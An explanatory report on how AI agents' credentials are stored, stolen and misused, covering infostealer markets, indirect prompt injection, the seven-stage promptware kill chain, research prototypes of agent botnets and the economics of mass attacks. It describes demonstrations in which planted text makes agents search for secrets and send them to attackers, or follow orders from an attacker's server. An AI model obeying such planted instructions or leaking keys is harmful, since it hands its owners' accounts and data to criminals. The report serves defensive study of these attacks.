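# Credential theft and remote control through compromised AI agents

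## AI agents, the secrets they hold and the trade in stolen access

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, browse the web, run code or send messages. To do these things for someone, an agent needs that person's credentials, such as a database password or a key for an email service. Credentials, also called secrets, are anything that proves identity to a computer system. A thief who copies an agent's credentials can act under a false identity, a risk that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, classifies as impersonation. An outsider can also steer the agent into logging in and doing the work, without copying any credentials. An agent is compromised when an outsider controls its secrets or actions.

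Programs have held passwords for decades, and criminals have stolen them for about as long. Agents change where the copies go. A conventional application keeps a secret in a dedicated store and a few trusted processes, as Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, point out. An agent brings a lasting conversation, retrieved documents, execution records and visible output, and a copy can settle in any of them. (Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic AI, which makes a credential vault, so they have a product to sell. The point is easy to check against the documentation of ordinary agents.)

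### One task and the secrets it touches

Suppose the nightly sales report at a small online shop has stopped arriving. A developer there asks an agent on her laptop to find the fault, fix it and tell her colleagues on Slack, the workplace chat service. The shop is fictional, but real products store data in the ways described below.

An AI agent holds secrets before it receives a request. To reach the language model on the provider's servers, it needs an API key, a long string that a service issues to a program in place of a username and password. *MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious agent tools, reports that these keys are commonly stored in a small text file named .env. They are then loaded into environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts and that any program it launches normally inherits. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic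 AI* (2026) found that many agent frameworks guide developers to store keys this way, unencrypted.

The agent also connects to Slack and the shop's database through MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Each connection needs its own credential, and these tend to end up in one configuration file, so an attacker who reads that file gets all of them. In *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026), a researcher at the security company Netwrix examined 14 AI tools and noted that one such file could hold the tokens for a code repository, a chat workspace and a production database.

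Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally keeps its own login in the encrypted keychain on a Mac, but in an ordinary file on Linux that only the user's account has permission to read. That permission keeps out other people who share the computer, but not malware running under the user's account.

Agents also have memory files, which *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) describes as readable text on disk that an agent loads into every new session. They are meant for preferences and project rules, but if the developer once told her agent to remember the test server's password, they contain that too.

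The agent opens the report script, reads its settings and lists the running processes to see whether something has hung. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes how a routine debugging command at this point can print the full command line of a running experiment, including an API key. An agent adds each tool's output to a running transcript and sends that transcript to the model at the next turn. So the key goes from the laptop to the provider's servers, and goes out again with later turns, although nobody typed it or asked for it. Scanners that look for a key in its usual form, a name followed by an equals sign and a value, easily miss one in the middle of a command line.

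Anthropic warns that Claude Code also saves anything that passes through a tool in a plaintext transcript on the laptop, including any credential a command prints. Claude Code keeps these files for 30 days by default. On its own servers, Anthropic keeps data for 30 days under its standard commercial terms, and for five years if a consumer has agreed to its use for improving models. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people run on their own machines, can store secrets in more places. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* lists the configuration file, a credentials folder, several databases, session transcripts and the workspaces where the agent runs code. OpenClaw always strips recognisable secrets from logs and transcripts, but its developers warn that transcripts can still include pasted secrets.

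By the time the sales report arrives again, the database password may exist in five or six places. Much the same would have happened if the developer had pasted it into the chat. Kenney and colleagues list conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages as places where a single pasted key gets duplicated, so deleting the chat message removes only one of the copies.

### Why a stolen token works from any machine

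Most of these secrets are bearer tokens, or behave like them. A bearer token is a credential that works equally well for anyone who holds it, with no further proof of identity. The definition in *RFC 6750*, the internet standard for such tokens (Jones and Hardt, 2012), specifies that holders do not have to prove possession of a cryptographic key.

When the agent requests a file from the code repository, it attaches the token to the request. The server checks that the token is genuine, is still valid and covers the file, then sends the file. These checks don't depend on the laptop, so unless the service has added others, anyone with a copy of the token can use it from a rented server in another country.

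API keys usually work the same way, as do session cookies, the strings that keep a browser logged in. According to Europol's *Steal, Deal and Repeat* (2025), these cookies often stay valid for a long time even when nobody is using the site. Passwords are a little harder for a thief to use, because many services also ask for a second factor, such as a code from a phone. A program signs messages with a private key but never sends the key itself, so nobody can intercept it in transit. However, a thief who copies the key file can sign messages just as the owner can.

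The issuer of a token can limit how useful it is to a thief. Scope is what the token permits. If the shop's Slack token only allows posting in one channel, it can't open the customer database. Expiry is when the token stops working, and Jones and Hardt recommend a lifetime of an hour or less. Revocation means cancelling the token early, which helps only once somebody has noticed the theft. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, argues for tokens that last for a single task, because they give even a successful attacker little time and access. These tokens require more engineering and more frequent logins.

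Short expiry protects less than it seems to, though. Claude Code's access tokens expire after about an hour, but Netwrix found that the same file also stores a refresh token, which lasts much longer and is used to get new access tokens. The file still works when copied to another computer. Anthropic replaces refresh tokens as people use them, so a theft may eventually lock the real user out, but the thief's first use succeeds. There is also a token for automated jobs that lasts a year. A design that relies on short-lived tokens can also be implemented incorrectly. GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-7h7g-x2px-94hj* (2026) concerns OpenClaw's pairing codes, which should have carried a temporary token for setting up a device but instead carried the long-lived shared token or password of the user's agent. Anyone with an old screenshot of the code could recover that token or password.

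A stronger remedy ties the token to its rightful sender. *RFC 9700*, the IETF's security advice for this family of tokens, recommends that servers require senders to prove they also know a particular secret. A thief who has only the token then cannot use it. This does not help if the secret was stored in the same folder as the token, or if the attacker gets the agent to use both without taking either.

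### The conventional trade

Criminals already have a supply chain for stolen credentials, and it needs no changes to take in those of an agent.

The shop's developer might click a search advertisement for a free program and install an infostealer, malware that copies passwords, tokens and files from the infected machine. Criminals also spread infostealers through phishing emails, app stores and fake pop-ups that trick people into running the malware themselves. One infostealer, Lumma, had infected more than 394,000 Windows computers before police acted against it in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals are turning stolen data into a thriving black market* (2025).

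The infostealer sends what it found to its operator in a package known in the trade as a log. In *From Stealers to Systems*, an investigation by the security company TrendAI, Boyton and Sancho followed one operation that supplied the malware and a control panel to more than 150 affiliates. The affiliates together collected over 30,000 logs in six months and kept 85% of the proceeds. They needed little technical skill but had to give acceptable answers to some screening questions.

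The logs are then sold on marketplaces such as Russian Market and 2easy, where buyers can search them. Other sellers offer tools that pick the working credentials out of the raw data. Some buyers are access brokers, criminals who obtain access to systems and sell it to others. A broker who finds the shop's network login in a log can test it and offer it for sale. The final buyer might be a fraudster who empties accounts, or an extortion group that copies the customer records and threatens to publish them. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026) reports that many victims now pay to prevent publication, whereas they once paid to get their data back.

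In real cases, the trade in stolen access often skips a step. Europol lists brokers, ransomware affiliates and fraudsters as direct customers of the infostealer trade, and some brokers break in themselves without buying a log.

Boyton and Sancho write that infostealer operators now put session tokens and authentication cookies first, because second factors have made plain passwords harder to use. A service issues these tokens and cookies after login is complete, so whoever holds them can skip both the password and the second factor. Agents rely on credentials of this sort. An agent running unattended cannot approve a login on its owner's phone, so the owner tends to give it a credential that works without approval.

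An outsider who obtains one of these secrets, the key to a paid language model account, can run the model at the owner's expense. This is called LLMjacking, a term that also covers using a model server that its owner left open to the internet.

### Botnets and command and control

An infostealer can steal data in a single run, while other malware remains on the machine and gives its operator lasting use of it. A botnet consists of many compromised systems controlled by one operator, who sends them new orders through a channel called command and control.

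In the simplest arrangement, the malware on each machine periodically contacts a server to check for commands, carries out any it receives and reports back. The infected machine opens the connection because firewalls generally allow outgoing traffic and block unsolicited incoming connections. The operator can change the commands at any time, so a botnet has no fixed purpose. Smokeloader, which police disrupted in 2025, ran as a rental business. Europol says customers used its access to victims' machines to record keystrokes, deploy ransomware and mine cryptocurrency.

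The channel is also the weak point, because machines that cannot reach their server receive no commands. Police therefore target servers and domain names. The length of the disruption varies. According to Boyton and Sancho, Lumma's operators were back at their usual pace within days of the seizure of about 2,300 of its domains.

Attackers may not need malware on an agent's machine for command and control. They may be able to use content-driven control, which means steering the agent through text it reads. An agent acts on text, so an attacker who can write somewhere it regularly looks may be able to leave orders there.

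### Three routes to a compromised agent

An outsider can copy the agent's files, plant text that it will read, or message it directly. Each method requires a different kind of access and leaves different traces.

Copying an agent's files is ordinary theft that requires malware on the machine or some other way to read the disk. The agent doesn't need to be running, and the malware doesn't need to be designed to target agents. Hudson Rock, a company that tracks infostealing malware, has reported one case in which it collected an OpenClaw user's files in a general sweep. Owners sometimes expose the files themselves by publishing a configuration file along with some code. The agent's own records show nothing unusual afterwards because the stolen credentials are used elsewhere, but the services it connects to may record a login from an unfamiliar machine.

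In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a comment in a code repository, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. This works because the model receives the user's request and the attacker's content as one stretch of text, with no reliable way to tell which words carry authority. Kenney and colleagues write that no published defence fully prevents it. The attacker needs no access to the laptop and no stolen key. An agent is worth attacking this way because it combines three abilities that Ristig and Hill (2026) describe for IBM in *What OpenClaw reveals about agentic AI security risks*: it can reach private data, read material from strangers and send things out. The agent's requests look normal to the services involved because they come from the right machine with the right token.

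The simplest method is to connect to the agent directly. Some agents accept messages over a network, and an owner may leave that interface open to the whole internet with a weak password or none. An intruder who gets in can ask the agent for the secrets it holds. OpenClaw's developers say that they built it for a single trusted operator and that it does not protect users who share an agent from each other if some are hostile, so an intruder has much the same authority over the agent as its owner. The agent's records would show a conversation that the owner never had.

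Some cases are hard to classify. Ristig and Hill describe a flaw called ClawJacked, in which a malicious website guessed its way into an OpenClaw agent running on the visitor's own computer and took it over. This fits better under direct access than under indirect prompt injection, where they place it, because the site did not wait for the agent to read anything, even though the agent was not open to the internet. Skills, the add-on packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do, must be classified by their contents. An attacker who uses a skill to install an infostealer is copying files, while one whose skill contains only instructions for the agent is planting text.

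Attackers can also move from one route to another. Netwrix describes a hypothetical case in which someone with stolen Claude Code tokens joins a remote-control session that the victim left running and issues commands in it. Such a case belongs under the route the attacker first used to get in, which here is copying files.

An agent can also do harm without an attacker. It may delete the wrong folder, or paste a key into a public bug report because the key was in the error message. Kenney and colleagues list both ordinary model error and prompt injection as triggers for disclosure, and nobody could tell from the leaked key alone which had occurred. In this report, the agent counts as compromised only if an outsider obtains the key or helped cause the leak.

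Criminals can also use AI as a tool without involving a victim's agent. Europol describes networks that get coding help and call-centre scripts from language models, and use voice bots to screen potential victims before a human takes over the call. This overlaps with the theft of access in LLMjacking, where a criminal can run a language model for such work on somebody else's key.

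## How text can do the work of malware

Malware is a set of instructions that a computer carries out for someone other than its owner. Text planted where an agent will read it can do the same job without being installed. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Nassi, Schneier and Brodt, 2026) calls such text promptware, which it defines as any input, including images and sound, that someone gives to an application built on a language model in order to misuse the application's permissions.

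Prompt injection can't be prevented the way SQL injection can. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and a badly written website runs them. The fix is to send commands and data to the database separately, but a language model doesn't separate the two. Nassi and colleagues cite a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that treating the two attacks as analogous is a serious mistake.

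They argue that serious attacks of this kind happen in several steps. They borrow the term "kill chain" from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, whose model divides an intrusion into stages so that defenders can stop it at any of them. The first version of their own kill chain, from January 2026, had five stages, and a revision the next month had seven.

### Seven stages, in code and in text

Suppose a stranger sends the online shop a support request, which joins the tickets that the developer's agent summarises each morning.

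The chain begins with initial access. Malware has to get onto a machine, for instance through an attachment or a flaw in an exposed program, but planted text only has to enter the model's context, the material it is working from. This happens as soon as the agent reads the ticket.

The next step is privilege escalation, in which malware that starts with an ordinary user's rights gains an administrator's. Planted text cannot give an agent new rights, so the attacker tries to make the model use its existing rights in ways it would normally refuse because of its training. This is called jailbreaking, and it can involve role play or disguised wording. In AgentFlayer, a demonstration against the coding assistant Cursor, for example, the planted ticket referred to secret keys by a harmless-sounding name.

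This is the weakest of the parallels. *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem* (2026), a review by the security company Kodem, points out that the limits that matter are outside the model, in tool permissions and approval steps, and that many damaging failures need no jailbreak. Nassi and colleagues themselves acknowledge that an attacker can skip this stage if the model would do what the text requests anyway.

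Intruders usually study a target before they break in, but promptware does its reconnaissance afterwards. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), in an essay also called *The Promptware Kill Chain*, explain that it gets the model to reveal its tools, connected services and data. The stranger therefore doesn't need to know beforehand that the shop uses Slack.

Malware typically persists by starting whenever the machine does. An attacker using text instead needs to store it somewhere the agent will read again. Text in an email archive or document store is retrieved only when the application looks up something similar, and newer material gradually displaces it. Text in the agent's memory is more dependable because the application loads it into every session. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Zombie Agents* that an agent can save such text through its normal memory updates after reading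 a poisoned source once, during a harmless task.

A compromised agent does not need a dedicated command-and-control server like the one a conventional bot contacts for orders. It can fetch a web page at intervals and follow whatever instructions are on it. The attacker changes the instructions by editing the page.

Lateral movement means spreading to other systems or users. Malware does this through network flaws and stolen passwords. Planted text spreads through the agent's ordinary connections. An email assistant may copy it into outgoing messages, or one program may pass it to another, as when a customer's ticket syncs into the developers' task list.

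Whether the text keeps spreading depends on how many other agents each compromised agent passes it to. Suppose each compromised email agent passes it to an average of 0.5 other email agents and 0.6 coding agents, and each compromised coding agent passes it to an average of 0.5 other coding agents and 0.6 email agents. Neither group could sustain the spread alone, but together each generation of compromised agents is 1.1 times as large as the last. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) works through a similar example, which also uses invented values, with a growth factor of 1.092. Isolating the agents and restricting what persists lowers the factor to 0.381, and the spread dies out.

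The last stage, actions on objective, is the theft, fraud or sabotage that the attacker wanted. Malware can do whatever its rights on the machine permit, while the damage from planted text depends on which tools the agent has, what those tools may do and whether a person must approve each step. An agent that can run code is the worst case because the attacker can use it to install ordinary malware.

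### How far the documented attacks went

Nassi and colleagues coded 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and recorded which of the seven stages each one included. They describe the cases as prominent or documented but give no formal rule for choosing them. Most of the cases are demonstrations by researchers.

| Stages included | Cases in 2023 | Cases in 2024 | Cases from 2025 to January 2026 | All periods |
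|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Three | 2 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Four | 0 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Five | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Six or seven | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any number | 3 | 12 | 21 | 36 |

These figures count stages regardless of order, so a case can include the last stage without several of the earlier ones. One five-stage demonstration, which had no reconnaissance or command-and-control stage, used a calendar invitation to make Google's assistant start a video call and stream the user.

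In the paper's table, 22 cases have four or more stages. The abstract gives 21, and the introduction gives 15, which is the table's figure for the latest period alone. The authors see attacks growing longer, and attacks have grown longer since 2023. But the share with at least four stages rose from 7 of 12 in 2024 to 15 of 21 afterwards, and that rise would disappear if three of the later cases were coded differently. In response to the paper's first version, Kodem asked whether two analysts would classify the same incident the same way, and complained that the paper mixed research with press stories and blog posts.

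Fewer cases reached the later stages. Half achieved persistence, 11 achieved lateral movement, and only two had command and control that worked through text alone. One of these was against ChatGPT in October 2024, and the other, against Microsoft Copilot in January 2026, lasted no longer than the session. In several other cases, the planted text led the agent to run code, and conventional malware then maintained control.

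A collection like this can show that each step works in at least one setting, but it is a poor guide to what criminals do, because researchers choose their own targets and have good reason to build the longest chain they can. Matsuoka adds that steps demonstrated separately don't amount to an observed campaign. Matsuoka's paper considers an extreme scenario in which hidden instructions lie dormant in many agents until a signal sets off destruction in all of them. Matsuoka found no public case of this up to August 5, 2026.

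### The chain of credential exposure

The promptware chain follows the attacker's text. Kenney and colleagues follow the secret instead, and their chain also has five stages.

1. Introduction: somebody puts a reusable secret where the agent can reach it, such as a chat message or a configuration file.
2. Propagation: copies spread through the agent's records, as the shop's database password did.
3. Trigger: planted text, a malicious tool response or an ordinary model error leads to a request for the secret's disclosure or misuse.
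4. Execution: a service accepts the credential and carries out whatever it permits, perhaps deleting records or running up a bill.
5. Persistence: the token goes on working for whoever has it, away from the agent and outside its owner's control.

The promptware and credential chains meet at the trigger. In the AgentFlayer demonstration, the planted ticket caused Cursor to search the developer's files for credentials and send them to an attacker's website. This completes the promptware chain but is only the third stage of the credential chain, since nobody has used the stolen credentials yet.

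The first two stages of the credential chain also need no attacker, because the owner and the agent's software complete them, often months before anyone plants anything. Kenney and colleagues argue that developers can eliminate both stages by never letting the agent hold a reusable secret, and they tested a vault built on that principle. The vault would not stop an attacker from steering the agent into a harmful action that its owner had authorised it to take. The attacker would then complete the promptware chain without stealing any credentials.

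The two papers use the word "persistence" differently. Nassi and colleagues mean that the attacker's text stays in the agent, while Kenney and colleagues mean that a stolen token keeps working somewhere else. A victim of both needs to clear the text from the agent's memory and revoke the token, because neither step fixes the other problem.

### Comparing compromised agents with a botnet

People use "AI botnet" for at least two kinds of conventional botnet. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies the names that coding assistants invent when a user requests a popular project without giving its full address. An attacker can register such a name and put instructions there that lead the assistant to install a bot. The researchers built no botnet and exposed no outsiders to malicious code, but the bot in such an attack would be an ordinary one. *New HalluSquatting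 Attack Could Trick AI Coding Assistants Into Installing Botnet Malware* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the assistant as the means of delivering the malware, not the malware itself.

AI can also help run a botnet. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) describes a man who used Google's coding agent to manage eight infected computers in a dental clinic. The criminal was directing the agent himself, and the bots were ordinary infected machines.

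In a botnet of AI agents, each bot would be an agent and its orders would be text. The closest thing to one is a research tool from March 2026, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes in *Agent Commander*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. Hijacked agents check in with his server and receive tasks from it.

Each of Rehberger's agents appears on a dashboard after it checks in, so he can count them and give tasks to individual agents. This requires a server that the agents report to. An attacker who only posts orders on a public page gives the same orders to every agent that reads it, and may never learn which ones did.

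The count is also less informative than in a normal botnet, because a check-in proves only that the agent followed the instruction to check in. With a hosted assistant such as ChatGPT, the count is of accounts rather than machines, because the planted text sits in the account's memory. The owner may use the account from several devices, and wiping one of them would not remove the text.

Sending new orders to a compromised agent works well because Rehberger can describe a goal in plain language and let the agent work out the steps, whereas the operator of a conventional botnet has to supply commands. Orders tend to reach agents more slowly, though. His method on OpenClaw relies on a routine check that runs every 30 minutes by default, while the dental clinic's computers contacted their server every five seconds.

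A compromise can survive a restart if the attacker's instructions are in a file or scheduled task that the agent will return to. The instructions are easy to remove once somebody notices them, since they may be only a few lines in a readable file. Sometimes the agent finds them itself, as one of Rehberger's OpenClaw agents did while summarising its notes for the day.

Compromised agents follow commands less reliably than conventional bots. A conventional bot runs the commands it receives, and if one fails, the cause is usually technical. Some of Rehberger's agents followed their commands only in part, and one began to ignore them altogether. He expects that attackers "will lose control of what happens exactly".

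The tests by Spira and colleagues give some idea of the range, although they covered a single instruction rather than lasting control. Once an assistant had fetched the planted text, the attack succeeded in as few as 6 of 17 trials with one combination of product and model, and in every trial with several others. The models dated from 2025 and early 2026, and each combination had at most 20 trials.

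An attacker with enough agents could tolerate their unreliability in a simple task, such as collecting whatever keys turn up. A coordinated attack on one website at a set time would require more reliable agents.

A botnet of agents also depends on the companies that supply the models. When a provider changes a model or its filters, the change affects every agent that uses the model, and a jailbreak that worked before may stop working. Antivirus companies also push out updates centrally, but those updates have to recognise the malware, whereas a model upgrade might break an attacker's control by accident.

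This protection has gaps. A provider cannot change a model that someone has downloaded and runs at home. Owners also often assign routine checks to a cheaper model, which tends to be easier to fool. And because many agents run on the same few models, they are vulnerable in the same way at the same time. When Spira and colleagues requested one popular skill through four different models, 38 of 40 attempts produced the same wrong name, so an attacker who registered that name could have caught nearly all of them.

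There is little sign yet of criminals running agents this way. Google and Forcepoint each searched the public web for planted instructions, and neither found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). But searches of the public web could miss instructions sent by email or kept on a private server.

### Whether "malware" is the right word

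Kodem, which sells security software, calls the malware label "evocative—but imprecise". Planted text contains no executable program. Whether it persists is often a matter of chance, its spread depends on how people have connected their tools, and its effects depend on permissions. Kodem prefers to describe the attacks as exploits against agentic applications. Even "exploit" is slightly inaccurate, because the model is following instructions, as its makers intended, and there may be no programming mistake to exploit.

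Nassi and colleagues accept that there is no bug to patch and build this into their definition of promptware. It has to act through the language model, so they exclude attacks that exploit a classic kind of software flaw to corrupt a program's memory. They classify promptware as malware because it has a malicious purpose and follows a familiar sequence of steps, though they grant that stages can blur together and that attackers may skip some.

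The lack of a software flaw is a weak reason not to call such text malware. An infostealer that someone installs from a fake pop-up exploits no software flaw either. It runs with the user's rights because the user started it, but people still call it malware.

Kodem's point about permissions is harder to answer. A malicious file does much the same thing on any machine that can run it, which is why scanners look for known files. The same planted sentence may do nothing to an agent that can only summarise web pages, but cause an agent that can make payments to empty an account. Someone defending the second agent learns more from its permissions than from the text. Nassi and colleagues similarly advise assuming that hostile text will get in and limiting what it can do.

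## Why attackers may prefer many easy targets

An opportunistic attacker puts little effort into each of many targets and exploits whichever ones turn out to be vulnerable. A spy starts with a particular ministry or company and keeps looking for a way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hackers Automate Cyber-Attacks With AI-Powered Claude Code* (2025) describes a campaign in which hackers who probably worked for the Chinese state chose about thirty organisations themselves, then had Claude Code do 80 to 90% of the work. They got into a small number. Extortionists who pick their victims also start with a particular target, usually a company that can afford to pay.

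The small online shop would interest neither of them, but the opportunist would target it because the API key on its developer's laptop works as well as any other for accessing a language model.

### Reach against effort

Close to two billion people used the internet in 2010, many of them without basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to be harmed each year. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, thought the cost of attacks explained this. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010), he separates scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on how many people they reach, from attacks that take effort for each victim. One spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. At the minimum wage, that would pay for 386 hours of work, so an attacker who spent an hour on each victim could reach 386 people.

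Herley cites an experiment in which 16% of recipients fell for generic phishing emails and 72% for personalised ones. But a 4.5-fold improvement can't make up for reaching 900,000 times fewer people. An attacker who personalises therefore needs victims worth far more than average, and needs to be able to identify them from the outside. Few people are worth that much, since fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. Everyone else mostly faces attacks that cost almost nothing per person.

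This conflicts with the usual rule that a system is only as strong as its weakest link. That rule applies to a spy, who needs only one gap in one place. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that a mass attack has to be profitable on average, counting all the people it fails against. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally get into a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than those accounts would bring in.

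Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, call the two strategies breadth and depth, and observe that attackers have almost never managed both at once. They value an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building a way to exploit it. By this measure, little-used software is safer than its quality warrants, because an exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less.

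### What an attack on agents has to earn

Herley subtracts a total cost from the attacker's takings. Splitting that cost into a fixed part and a part for each target gives a formula for stealing secrets from agents:

profit = N × p × v − F − N × c

Here N is the number of agents the attacker reaches, p is the chance that a given agent yields a usable secret, and v is the secret's resale value. F is the fixed cost, such as the time it takes to write and test the planted text, and c is the cost of reaching one more agent.

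Suppose an attacker reaches 100,000 agents, and one in a thousand yields a secret that sells for $20. Preparing the attack costs $500, and reaching each agent costs a tenth of a cent. These numbers are invented. The attacker spends $600, sells 100 secrets for $2,000 and makes a profit of $1,400. The table shows what happens when only one number changes.

| Invented case | Usable secrets | Income | Cost | Profit |
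|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | $2,000 | $600 | $1,400 |
| p falls from 0.1% to 0.03% | 30 | $600 | $600 | $0 |
| p falls to 0.02% | 20 | $400 | $600 | −$200 |
| N falls to 10,000 | 10 | $200 | $510 | −$310 |
| v falls to $2 | 100 | $200 | $600 | −$400 |
| c rises to 2 cents | 100 | $2,000 | $2,500 | −$500 |

In the starting case, the attack fails against 99,900 of 100,000 agents and still earns more than three times its cost. Unreliability therefore matters much less to this attacker than it would to a spy. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about language models that report flaws that don't exist. If 10% of attempts fail for that reason, the attacker loses 10% of the value and continues. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, likewise expect attackers to profit from small success rates across thousands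 of targets.

A public competition gives a rough sense of whether one in a thousand is a realistic value for p. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports over 271,000 attempts by 464 participants to steer agents with planted text, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models. Those rates are higher than 0.1%, but the contestants could see the agent's whole conversation, which a real attacker usually can't. p is also lower than the rate of successful injection because the agent must follow the planted text, hold a secret, and send it to the attacker while the secret still works. If 2% of agents followed the text and 5% of those sent out a usable secret, p would be 0.1%.

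A larger N lowers the success rate an attacker needs, because it spreads the fixed cost over more agents. With a million agents, the attack in the example would break even at a success rate of 0.0075%. No number of agents would make it break even below 0.005%, or one agent in 20,000, because the average income per agent would be less than the tenth of a cent spent on reaching each one. The same attack on an obscure product with 10,000 users loses money, even though each user is just as vulnerable.

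### Making the attack unprofitable

Patching lowers p. Suppose a fix fully protects everyone who installs it, and 80% of owners do. Then p falls to 0.02% and the attack loses $200. An attacker who expects this loss won't build the attack, so the fix also protects the 20% who never installed it.

That only works if owners install the fix before the attacker spends the $500. Once the money is spent, attacking another agent is worthwhile as long as it brings in more than a tenth of a cent, which it does until 95% of owners have installed the fix. Patching late still protects the owners who do it, but it does much less to protect others.

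Short-lived tokens mainly lower v. A token that lasts an hour may expire before a buyer can use it, and buyers who know this will pay less. At $2 a secret, the attacker in the example would need a success rate of 0.3% to break even, ten times as high as before. Expiry helps less against a thief who uses each token automatically within minutes or has also copied the refresh token.

The resale value also depends on how many other thieves are selling. Herley argues that mass attacks turn whatever they steal into a commodity, so its price drops as more attackers join in. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, considers getting the money out the harder part of the business. Banks can reverse most transfers once somebody reports a fraud, so a thief needs a money mule, who accepts the reversible transfer and sends the money on by an irreversible route. Each mule can handle only one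 or two transfers, so a thief with a million bank passwords and ten mules can empty perhaps twenty accounts.

Agents' secrets may be easier to sell than bank passwords because someone who buys a key for LLMjacking can use it straight away, without a money mule. The key keeps working until the provider cancels it or the owner notices the bill.

The last possibility is to raise c. In the example, one and a half cents per agent is enough to wipe out the profit. Herley suggests creating phantom targets, such as fake online bank accounts, that look worthwhile but waste an attacker's effort. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) develops this idea for attackers who use language models. It proposes decoys that remember each intruder, so that a returning attacker finds the fake system as he left it and keeps spending on it. In the paper's tests, this approach cut the defender's cost of running a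 decoy session by around 63% compared with a session generated entirely by a language model. The decoys' cost to attackers remains unmeasured, so the case for them is still mostly theoretical.

### An attacker who moved on

Amazon has documented a criminal who behaved much as Herley would expect. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, reports that a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026. These devices are Fortinet firewalls that guard an organisation's network and often let staff log in from outside. AWS thinks the attacker was one person or a small group, probably after money.

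The attacker scanned the internet for exposed FortiGate management pages and tried commonly reused passwords on those that didn't require a second factor. This didn't involve exploiting any flaw in the FortiGate software. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to help plan the attack and to write most of the tools. The attacker then took more credentials from the devices' configuration files to get into the networks behind them.

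Past that point, the attacker had mixed results. AWS found that several organisations lost their complete credential databases, but many other attempts failed because the victim had patched a service or closed a port. In their notes, the attacker described one victim's main systems as well protected. When they met defences like these, they moved on to easier targets.

That fits the economic account, but lack of skill would explain it too. AWS says the attacker couldn't compile custom exploits or work out why an attempt had failed, and an attacker who can't break into a target will move on whether or not persisting would be profitable. AWS learned of the campaign because the attacker had left plans and victims' data on a publicly accessible server, and more careful criminals are less likely to appear in such reports. AWS gives no figure for what the attacker earned, so the case doesn't show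 that the campaign made a profit.

The attacker used AI services as tools and the stolen credentials came from ordinary firewalls, so no compromised agents were involved. The case supports the assumption that some criminals attack many targets and abandon the difficult ones, but it is not evidence of how often an agent would reveal a secret.

### When individual attention becomes cheap

Herley's argument depends on individual attention taking a lot of work, and Carlini and colleagues think language models are greatly reducing that work. They expect attackers to go after little-used software that was never worth a person's time, and to tailor the attack to each victim once they have access.

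They tested the second idea on half a million emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. A conventional scanner cost $1.50 to run and found slightly more than 300 passwords. A language model found over 600, with fewer false alarms, but the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. A more capable model worked out from one employee's emails that he was having an affair, which a blackmailer could use, but running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars.

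For the first idea, Carlini and colleagues had a model examine 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It flagged 54, of which 19 were vulnerable, three of them severely. This cost $270. They judged that the approach would probably not be profitable in 2025, but expected it to become so as prices fell.

Whether personalising phishing emails is profitable can depend on fractions of a cent. Each email in the spam campaign Herley discusses earned less than a thousandth of a cent. If personalisation made the emails 4.5 times as effective, it would add at most about three thousandths of a cent per email. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating one personalised email at 0.2 to 0.4 cents, around a hundred times too much for that campaign. Model prices have fallen by that much before. Carlini and colleagues note that GPT-4o-mini was over 100 times cheaper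 than the original GPT-4, and better at finding passwords.

By autumn 2026, at least one criminal had used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 online shops and other retail sites in four countries, according to NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters report. His instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. The agents broke into over 100 sites, typically after about 23 hours of probing, and some of their methods impressed Snorre Fagerland, the security researcher who found the operation. Fagerland estimated that it used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or $50 for each successful break-in. The average attempt, including failures, cost about $5, according to *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026), a Russian-language account of the same campaign.

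An hour of minimum-wage labor cost about $7 in Herley's comparison. This hacker paid less than that per site, and a successful break-in took his agents most of a day. Almost any online shop would do as a victim, but each was attacked individually. Herley had divided attacks into two categories on the assumption that these two features didn't occur together.

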